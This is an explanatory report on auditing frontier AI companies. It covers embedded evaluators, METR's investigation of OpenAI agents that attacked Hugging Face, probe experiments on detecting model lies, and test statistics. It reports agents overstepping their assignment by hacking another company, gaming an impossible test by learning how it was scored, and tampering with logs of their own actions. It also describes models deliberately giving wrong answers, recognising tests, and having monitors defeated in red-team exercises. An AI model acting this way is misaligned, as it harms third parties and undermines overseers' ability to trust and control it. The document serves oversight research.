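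No firm can build a product to the word "fairness", which is the most practical defence of having private associations write the standards, but the detail doesn't have to come from them. According to the draft of EN 18286, the Act's essential requirements are written to support conformity assessment "even in the absence of harmonized standards". Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), published practical guidance on human oversight while the standard was unfinished. The Commission can also write binding "common specifications" if the standards are late or deal poorly with fundamental rights, and providers who follow these get the same presumption of conformity. The Commission would still need engineers to help, but it is answerable to the European Parliament and would be responsible for the choices about rights.

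Nobody can tell whether the Act's product checks reduce harm, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The exemption for older products may eventually help researchers find out. They could compare hiring programs that first went on sale shortly before 2 December 2027 with those that first went on sale shortly after. They would have to account for possible differences between companies that rushed to beat the deadline and those that didn't, and they would need employers' hiring records, which the Act does not require anyone to publish.

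## Outside auditors inside the leading AI companies

The EU's product checks begin when a company wants to put an AI system on the market, but a model can do damage long before that. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during one of OpenAI's own tests, and most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. (An agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) To assess that kind of risk, outsiders have to see what goes on inside the company, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving a few of them that access.

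### A proposal to audit the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) describes how such audits might work. It defines a "frontier" model as one no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would have deep but secure access to non-public information. They would verify the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

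The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- People may deliberately misuse a model, for example to carry out a cyberattack.
- A model may do something nobody intended, such as giving false medical information or pursuing the wrong goal.
- Thieves may steal a model or its users' data.
- Widespread use may have social effects, such as addiction to chatbots or encouragement of self-harm.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation because a sound part can give a false impression of the rest. For example, an auditor who tested only a company's chatbot could find nothing wrong, even if the company's engineers were using a more powerful version that nobody monitored. The proposed audits therefore cover software, computing hardware and governance, such as who can stop a launch.

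An auditor would also state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a new review, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor normally returns once a year.

Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have since taken on this kind of work. They know the practical difficulties well, and their organisations stand to gain if the idea is widely adopted.

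### How much the auditor takes on trust

The proposal grades audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | Could the company deceive the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, with information the company provides | Much of what the company says | Yes |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company says | Yes, but with more difficulty |
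| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Still possible |
| AAL-4 | The same full range, with the strongest verification | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | Not on anything that matters to the conclusion |

If a company claims to monitor every AI agent its staff use, an auditor at AAL-1 could test the monitor on one system and read the company's list of the others. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview engineers and compare the list with records of which teams use the company's computers. That would probably expose a project that somebody had forgotten to list, but it might not expose one that managers had kept out of both the list and the computer records. For AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that no hidden project existed, which would presumably mean accounting for all the company's computing hardware.

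Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and therefore that no audit could yet rule out serious deception by the company being audited. They called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

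In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outside evaluators who work inside a company are called embedded evaluators.

Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had started work. Sizov's *Anthropic allows independent researchers to look "under the hood"* (2026, in Ukrainian) puts the team at six people and quotes the terms.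 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, covers four organisations.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's models, safety practices and handling of risk | An agreed subject for each organisation |
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data, documents and staff |
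| Who pays | METR takes no fee but accepts free use of AI models | METR and Transluce take no fee, and OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Delay | METR's first report came out a week after its work on site ended | OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication |
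| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Assessors write their own reports, with some subjects excluded |

In September, OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems, in one of the seven principles for outside assessors that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The request is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that hackers could exploit, but much less so when it describes a bad decision by managers.

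Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and Accenture, get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

Apollo Research has the assignment that looks most like an audit. It will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo and OpenAI have turned the ideal that AI models should stay under human control into four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting that control, that strong tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that any reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Evidence could count against each claim, which makes them far more useful than a principle such as "AI must be controllable", but they are hard to confirm. Apollo could disprove the claim about internal use with one clear example, but confirming it would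 depend on having complete records and recognising subversion in them.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. METR will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work.

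Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. OpenAI approves which staff take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how much the refusals mattered. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report.

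Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that such a model behaved like the one that attacked Hugging Face, it could tell the committee but not the public. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the programme as a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, though the two have not settled the details.

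### Six days at OpenAI

METR had already worked inside OpenAI that summer, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI learned of the breach a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

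Three researchers, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research, carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. Both sides had agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, how the agents worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intruders got, how training had produced the behaviour, and how good the planned fixes were.

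OpenAI supplied the two main sets of evidence: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and "thought". The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the main model, because OpenAI said it had shut the model down and closed it even to its own researchers.

They could still test whether the evidence was complete by comparing one set with the other. If OpenAI had withheld a busy agent's transcript, that agent's messages would have had no matching transcript. METR picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one, and concluded that the transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant message traffic. This was a good check for gaps, but it would not satisfy AAL-4, because a company determined to deceive could have removed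 an agent from both sets.

The investigators' persistence also made their report more reliable. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out the limits of this selection in their draft, and on the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. They revised the report significantly using the new data, which they would not have had if they had stopped after the planned two days.

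Some statements rest on OpenAI's word alone, including that nobody had redacted the transcripts and that the main model was never intended for release. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, which it said began on the day a model first gained administrator access to the software the agents later used for their messages. METR attributes such claims to OpenAI, so a careful reader can tell them apart from METR's own findings.

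Another weakness was that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, because nobody could read 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in six days. This took about $400,000 worth of free computing. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. The investigators caught it making mistakes and describing agents too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied to them. Anthropic took a similar risk when it used Claude to search for Claude's misconduct.

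The investigation still found that many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and that they worked together to find a way of cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined anyway. In at least 96 transcripts, agents tampered with the record of their own actions, though only in small and obvious trials. The numbers are well supported because they come from two sources that could be compared. The account of the agents' motives is less certain because it depends on excerpts that an AI model selected from what other AI models had written.

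OpenAI could redact anything non-public. It limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. METR says that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR relies on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It admits in a footnote that these concerns influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

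OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers some of what METR could not, including why the safeguards failed. OpenAI brought in advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and checked none of its claims. The public has an independent account of what the agents did but must rely mainly on OpenAI to explain why nobody stopped them. One reader, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and the sort of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash. The reader blamed OpenAI's terms rather than the investigators.

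### Publishing the conclusion without the evidence

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, and held about fifteen interviews. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because safety work may not keep up with much faster progress.

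They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. When they included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate.

METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

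Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report. That right was much broader than the redaction categories it announced in October, possibly because the work had started two months earlier. METR's next reports should show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee in the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, refusing to give the committee the full report or the missing information. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White wrote. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing details of how to speed up AI research could make the problem worse. But the committee could read the evidence in private, much as METR did, and White does not explain why that would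 be unsafe.

Outsiders who used to rely on Anthropic's word now rely on METR's, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent enough to be trusted.

### Better access and greater dependence

The main argument for embedding evaluators is that testing a finished model comes too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that some of the most serious risks arise while a company is still using a model internally, and that others depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The Hugging Face attack supports the point about internal use, since no test of OpenAI's released products would have exposed a research model that customers never used.

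Embedded evaluators can also find practical faults. METR lists two exercises, one at Anthropic in March and one at OpenAI in October, in which one or two people spent about three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Both exercises found new weaknesses. A company can fix a weakness once it knows about it, but nobody knows whether an agent would have exploited these, so the exercises don't measure how much harm was prevented.

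Speed is another advantage. METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI about two weeks after the attack ended, while OpenAI was still trying to understand it, and published four weeks later. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* suggests one way to audit companies without waiting for a crisis. Several companies gave METR access to their best internal models so it could assess each company as a whole, and METR plans to repeat the assessment regularly, whether or not anyone is releasing a model.

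Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. The essay appeared before Anthropic published its terms, but most of it still applies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

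Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. METR meets that standard reasonably well. It takes no fees for these assessments, and in August it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But METR still depends on the companies for access. Its value to the public comes from seeing what others cannot, and it would lose much of that value if companies stopped inviting it. The footnote in the Hugging Face report shows that its staff feel this pressure.

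Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is accurate for practical matters such as desks and laptops, but a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers and cannot be removed by the bank, while METR's access depends on a promise from Anthropic.

Critics have not shown that METR has softened a conclusion to please a company. It told readers that Anthropic had withheld most of the best evidence, which a captured evaluator would probably have hidden. Still, an outsider could hardly detect a softened conclusion when the evidence is secret, so structural safeguards matter more than METR's good record. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between audit firms and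 AI companies. How to pay auditors is a larger problem that affects every kind of audit.

Embedded evaluators can share the work with outside auditors. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a range of possible arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many outside auditors with more independence and less access. Using both would let outsiders check at least some of the embedded evaluators' findings on released models, but not their findings on internal models.

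### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn a lot from conversation. An engineer who mentions an odd result over lunch may point an evaluator to a file that nobody would have thought to request. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how freely the company's staff could talk.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job and that the company objected to how it was done. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers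 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has secrets to protect, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. But the dismissals can affect colleagues whoever is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who cannot tell exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to say very little to evaluators.

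Under the November agreements, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo may not publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over awkward facts that exist only in people's memories. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions. To reassure employees, OpenAI could publish a rule stating what they may tell an embedded assessor without asking permission, and promise not to punish anyone who follows it.

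### Laws and bills

Anthropic and OpenAI let these evaluators in voluntarily. Companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic mentions in its October announcement, but this pledge is not law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an outside audit. They must also report "critical safety incidents". According to Goyal and colleagues, the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting. Excluding behaviour during evaluations makes sense when a model misbehaves in a sealed test, but little sense once it has got out and broken into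 another company.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits, but only of hiring software. The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring audits of leading AI companies. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission may demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. But the Act does not require companies to undergo regular outside evaluations. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, goes further by calling for independent evaluations of the riskiest models. It is voluntary, however, and allows exceptions, such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

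California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Goyal and colleagues note that bills now in the US Congress would require audits of frontier companies. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which safety advocates consider weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

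Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it leaves open who would check their work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for that job, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

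## How much access, data and computing power an auditor needs

A law that requires audits of AI companies must also specify what the auditors may see. Companies resist deep access because it could expose trade secrets and users' data, while auditors usually want more. Until recently, both sides argued mostly from intuition. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments that measured how much an audit improves when the auditor gets more access, data or computing power. The improvement depended heavily on what the auditor was looking for.

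### The case for looking inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to the auditor's inputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each word |
| White-box | Everything inside, including the weights (the numbers that training sets) and the activations (the numbers the model computes for a particular input), plus the freedom to train the model further |
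| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and the company's own test results |

A black-box auditor can prove that a fault exists by finding an input that triggers it. But without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that a fault is absent, because a language model accepts too many possible inputs. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards failure. Some of the resulting inputs look like gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to try.

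The auditor can also train the model a little further. Researchers have almost entirely undone language models' safety measures by training the models on a small number of harmful examples. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may therefore still contain the information needed to do so, which matters if someone steals the model or if customers are allowed to train their own versions.

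*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it gives the auditor evidence about the actual system. A minimum may not be enough, so this is compatible with the view that auditors need deeper access. A company can give auditors deep access without handing over a copy of its model. Casper and colleagues suggest auditors could run their tests on the company's servers or work on its premises, as METR later did at Anthropic.

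### Replacing the auditor with a probe

To measure how much each resource helps an auditor, Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. The probe receives information from the audited model and outputs a verdict. They varied the probe's access to the model, the number of queries or transcripts it could use, and its size, which represented computing power. They trained a new probe for each combination, 64 times over, and tested it on cases that were not in its training data.

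If two combinations of access, data and computing power score equally well, an auditor can substitute one resource for another. For example, a regulator who can't persuade a company to give access to its model's internals might accept more queries instead.

The experiments measure success in two ways. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the auditor's estimates and the true values, so an auditor who is off by 0.05 on one model and 0.10 on another has an error of 0.075. AUROC is the probability that the auditor finds a randomly chosen lie more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

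No regulator could run this procedure on a real company, because it requires every level of access and knowing the correct answers in advance. It is meant to find patterns in the laboratory that might hold elsewhere. The scores are lower bounds on what an auditor could achieve with the same resources, since a better method might score higher.

### Fairness gaps and swapped answers

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. (New York's impact ratio divides one group's rate by another's instead of subtracting.) Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, on invented data with five inputs, including group membership. To get a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. For each estimate, the probe received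 4 to 100 queries and the classifier's answers to them.

For medium-sized and large probes, more queries reduced the mean absolute error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's internal workings reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so a black-box auditor, who already has those outputs, can calculate it. The main difficulty is chance. If a program advances about half of each group, a gap calculated from 50 men and 50 women will typically be off by around 10 percentage points. With 5,000 of each, it will typically be off by about one point. New York's auditors would therefore probably gain more from larger samples and complete data on applicants' sex and race than from the source code.

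The second task was to catch a company that cheats by reporting the program's answer to a different input. For example, the program might reject a woman's job application submitted by an auditor, and the company might report the answer to a similar application that the program accepted. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small classifiers. For each dishonest answer, they used the closest input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. Half of the answers the probe had to judge were honest.

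When the probe received only the yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "yes" looks the same whichever application produced it. Giving the probe the raw score behind each prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The probe was also given the neural network's hidden layers, which are the processing steps between input and output. The layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle one added almost nothing, and the one nearest the input added a further 0.05, probably because that layer retains more information about the input.

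Those gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though the average includes probes with very few queries. The benefit of access also depended on how cleverly the company cheated. When Goyal and colleagues used the nearest input with the opposite answer as the substitute, ignoring confidence, the substitutes fell close to the boundary between yes and no, and the raw score alone was enough to detect them almost perfectly.

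The simulated company swapped its answers but didn't fake the matching internal data. A real company might fake both, although faking many layers consistently would be harder than changing a "no" to a "yes". The simplest protection is for auditors to run the program themselves on equipment the company can't tamper with. At the lower AI Assurance Levels, they would often have to trust the company's reports.

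### Catching a chatbot's lies

The third experiment used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Anyone can download their weights. Their replies came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest answers. In each conversation, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. When instructed to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the hidden instruction.

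The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Text, word probabilities and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Text, word probabilities and six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts (0.92) did better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). The other five layers added very little, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. This suggests that a company could compromise by giving auditors the layer nearest the output and withholding the others.

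However, the results varied by model. With 3,000 transcripts and a small probe, the text alone gave an AUROC of 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, so a rule based on tests of one model could require too much or too little access for another.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on three kinds of lie that were not in their training data. In the first, a user with harmful intentions asked whether the model knew the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely said it did not. In the second, the model deliberately chose a wrong multiple-choice answer to such a question. In the third, it misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on the new kinds. On the deliberately wrong answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral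 did no better than chance.

More training data didn't help. With full access, the average score on new kinds of lie was 0.70 after training on 300 transcripts and 0.67 after training on 3,000. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to detect the effects of an instruction to deceive, which are absent when a model lies for another reason.

Of their results, this one matters most for certification, because auditors can train a detector only on lies they can collect or provoke, but customers want to know about lies that nobody has anticipated. An auditor who tested only the first kind could honestly report a score of 0.99 and be unable to tell from the results that the detector was much worse on other kinds. Auditors should at least keep one kind of lie out of training, report the detector's score on it separately, and list on the certificate the kinds they tested. Even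 then, the detector could score lower on the next unfamiliar kind.

### Does black-box access suffice after all?

The new results support Casper and colleagues on swapped answers and lies, but not on simple fairness gaps, where black-box access is nearly as good. Earlier evidence that Goyal and colleagues cite is also mixed. In one exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden objective. A team with access to the model's weights and training data discovered it, but a team that could only query the model did not. In another comparison, lie detectors that used a model's internal workings were only slightly better than those that didn't.

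The drop from 0.99 to 0.67 also weakens an example from Casper and colleagues, in which an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. They argue that if a classifier can't predict from the chatbot's internal workings whether the user is conservative or liberal, this is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample conversations. That is true if the classifier is good enough, but it may find nothing because it was trained on the wrong examples.

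Goyal and colleagues did not test the techniques that Casper and colleagues rely on most, such as calculating inputs that make a model fail, training it further or examining its training data. Two of their three experiments used classifiers far smaller than any chatbot. The third used much larger models, but the lies it examined came from a benchmark, and most of the leading companies' models are closed to this kind of study. The experiments are good evidence that the right level of access depends on the audit, but a lawmaker couldn't use them to set that level for a particular company.

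### What 3,000 clean tests prove

These experiments contained many lies and swapped answers for the probes to detect, but the most serious failures of a real system may be so rare that an auditor never sees one. The 0.6% limit for 500 chatbot conversations came from dividing three by the number of clean tests, a rule that follows from a short calculation.

Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of its uses. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

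(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. At a million uses a day, that allows up to about 1,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need three million tests without a failure.

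Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient had during a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make such a side effect seem more common than it is.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight widely used collections of up to 2,100 test prompts each. A tester needs 299 results in a row without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, and seven of the eight collections are large enough for that. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995, more than any of the collections contains. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would have no failures on AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time.

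Kaur concludes that such tests are useful for ruling out common failures but useless for very rare ones, and that testers should state which kind they claim to rule out. Few companies publish enough information for readers to check these claims. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

The number of failures predicted from a failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies each model's failure rate by the expected number of uses. In its tests, GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1% of answers. Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.1% of cases, far more often than GPT-OSS. How much safer one model looks than the other therefore depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure.

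### When the tests are too alike or too artificial

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system stays the same afterwards. Test collections often break the first assumption because they contain many variations on a few templates. A model that handles one version of a request will probably handle the next. Statisticians correct for this roughly by dividing the number of tests by

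1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 tests are then worth about 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

The second assumption is harder to satisfy. Kaur compared two well-known collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. An auditor who finds no failures on such prompts cannot infer a limit on failures in ordinary use unless they can show that results on the prompts are connected to results in ordinary use. The prompts are meant to resemble what real attackers type and may be closer to that, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could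 confirm this.

Even with a realistic prompt, an auditor who tries it only a few times can miss unsafe answers, because language models answer partly at random. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers prompts that produce an unsafe answer perhaps once in a million attempts. An auditor who runs such a prompt ten times will almost certainly see no unsafe answer.

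### Getting more out of fewer tests

Testers can learn more from a skilled attempt to break a model than from sending more ordinary prompts. Kaur gives the example of a skilled team that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If an auditor starts out thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the team fails to break it, the odds become nine to one that it is safe. With ordinary prompts, the auditor would need about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

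These percentages are invented. A real auditor would have to measure them by trying the team's methods on a model known to be unsafe and on an acceptable one, because a team that breaks every model it tests provides no evidence about whether a particular model is unsafe. Kaur notes that AI companies often build suitable unsafe models but almost never report how well their testers do against them.

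Another approach is to forecast failures before they happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while companies' models answer billions a day. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even when the answer it did produce was harmless. They then extrapolated from the ten most dangerous queries to the worst one in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

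A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the method assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. The method is still far more informative than "no failures in 900 tests". It works best when the auditor has access to the model's word probabilities, which Jones and colleagues mostly used to calculate the risks. A strictly black-box auditor would have to ask each question many times.

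The same kind of access helps an auditor compare two versions of a model. According to *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model often completes 2,000 runs without failure both before and after extra training, so these tests can't show whether the training made it safer. The ALE method makes the failure more common by adjusting the scores the model uses to pick its words. It then measures the failure rate under that adjustment and uses it to estimate the rate in normal operation.

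### When a model recognises the test

This arithmetic holds only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research tested whether leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The models were surprisingly good at it, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Newer models may recognise tests more often. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos model mentioned being tested more often than its predecessors did.

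*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model commented so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable. That was the right decision, but it would be harder for a certifier whose income depends on issuing certificates.

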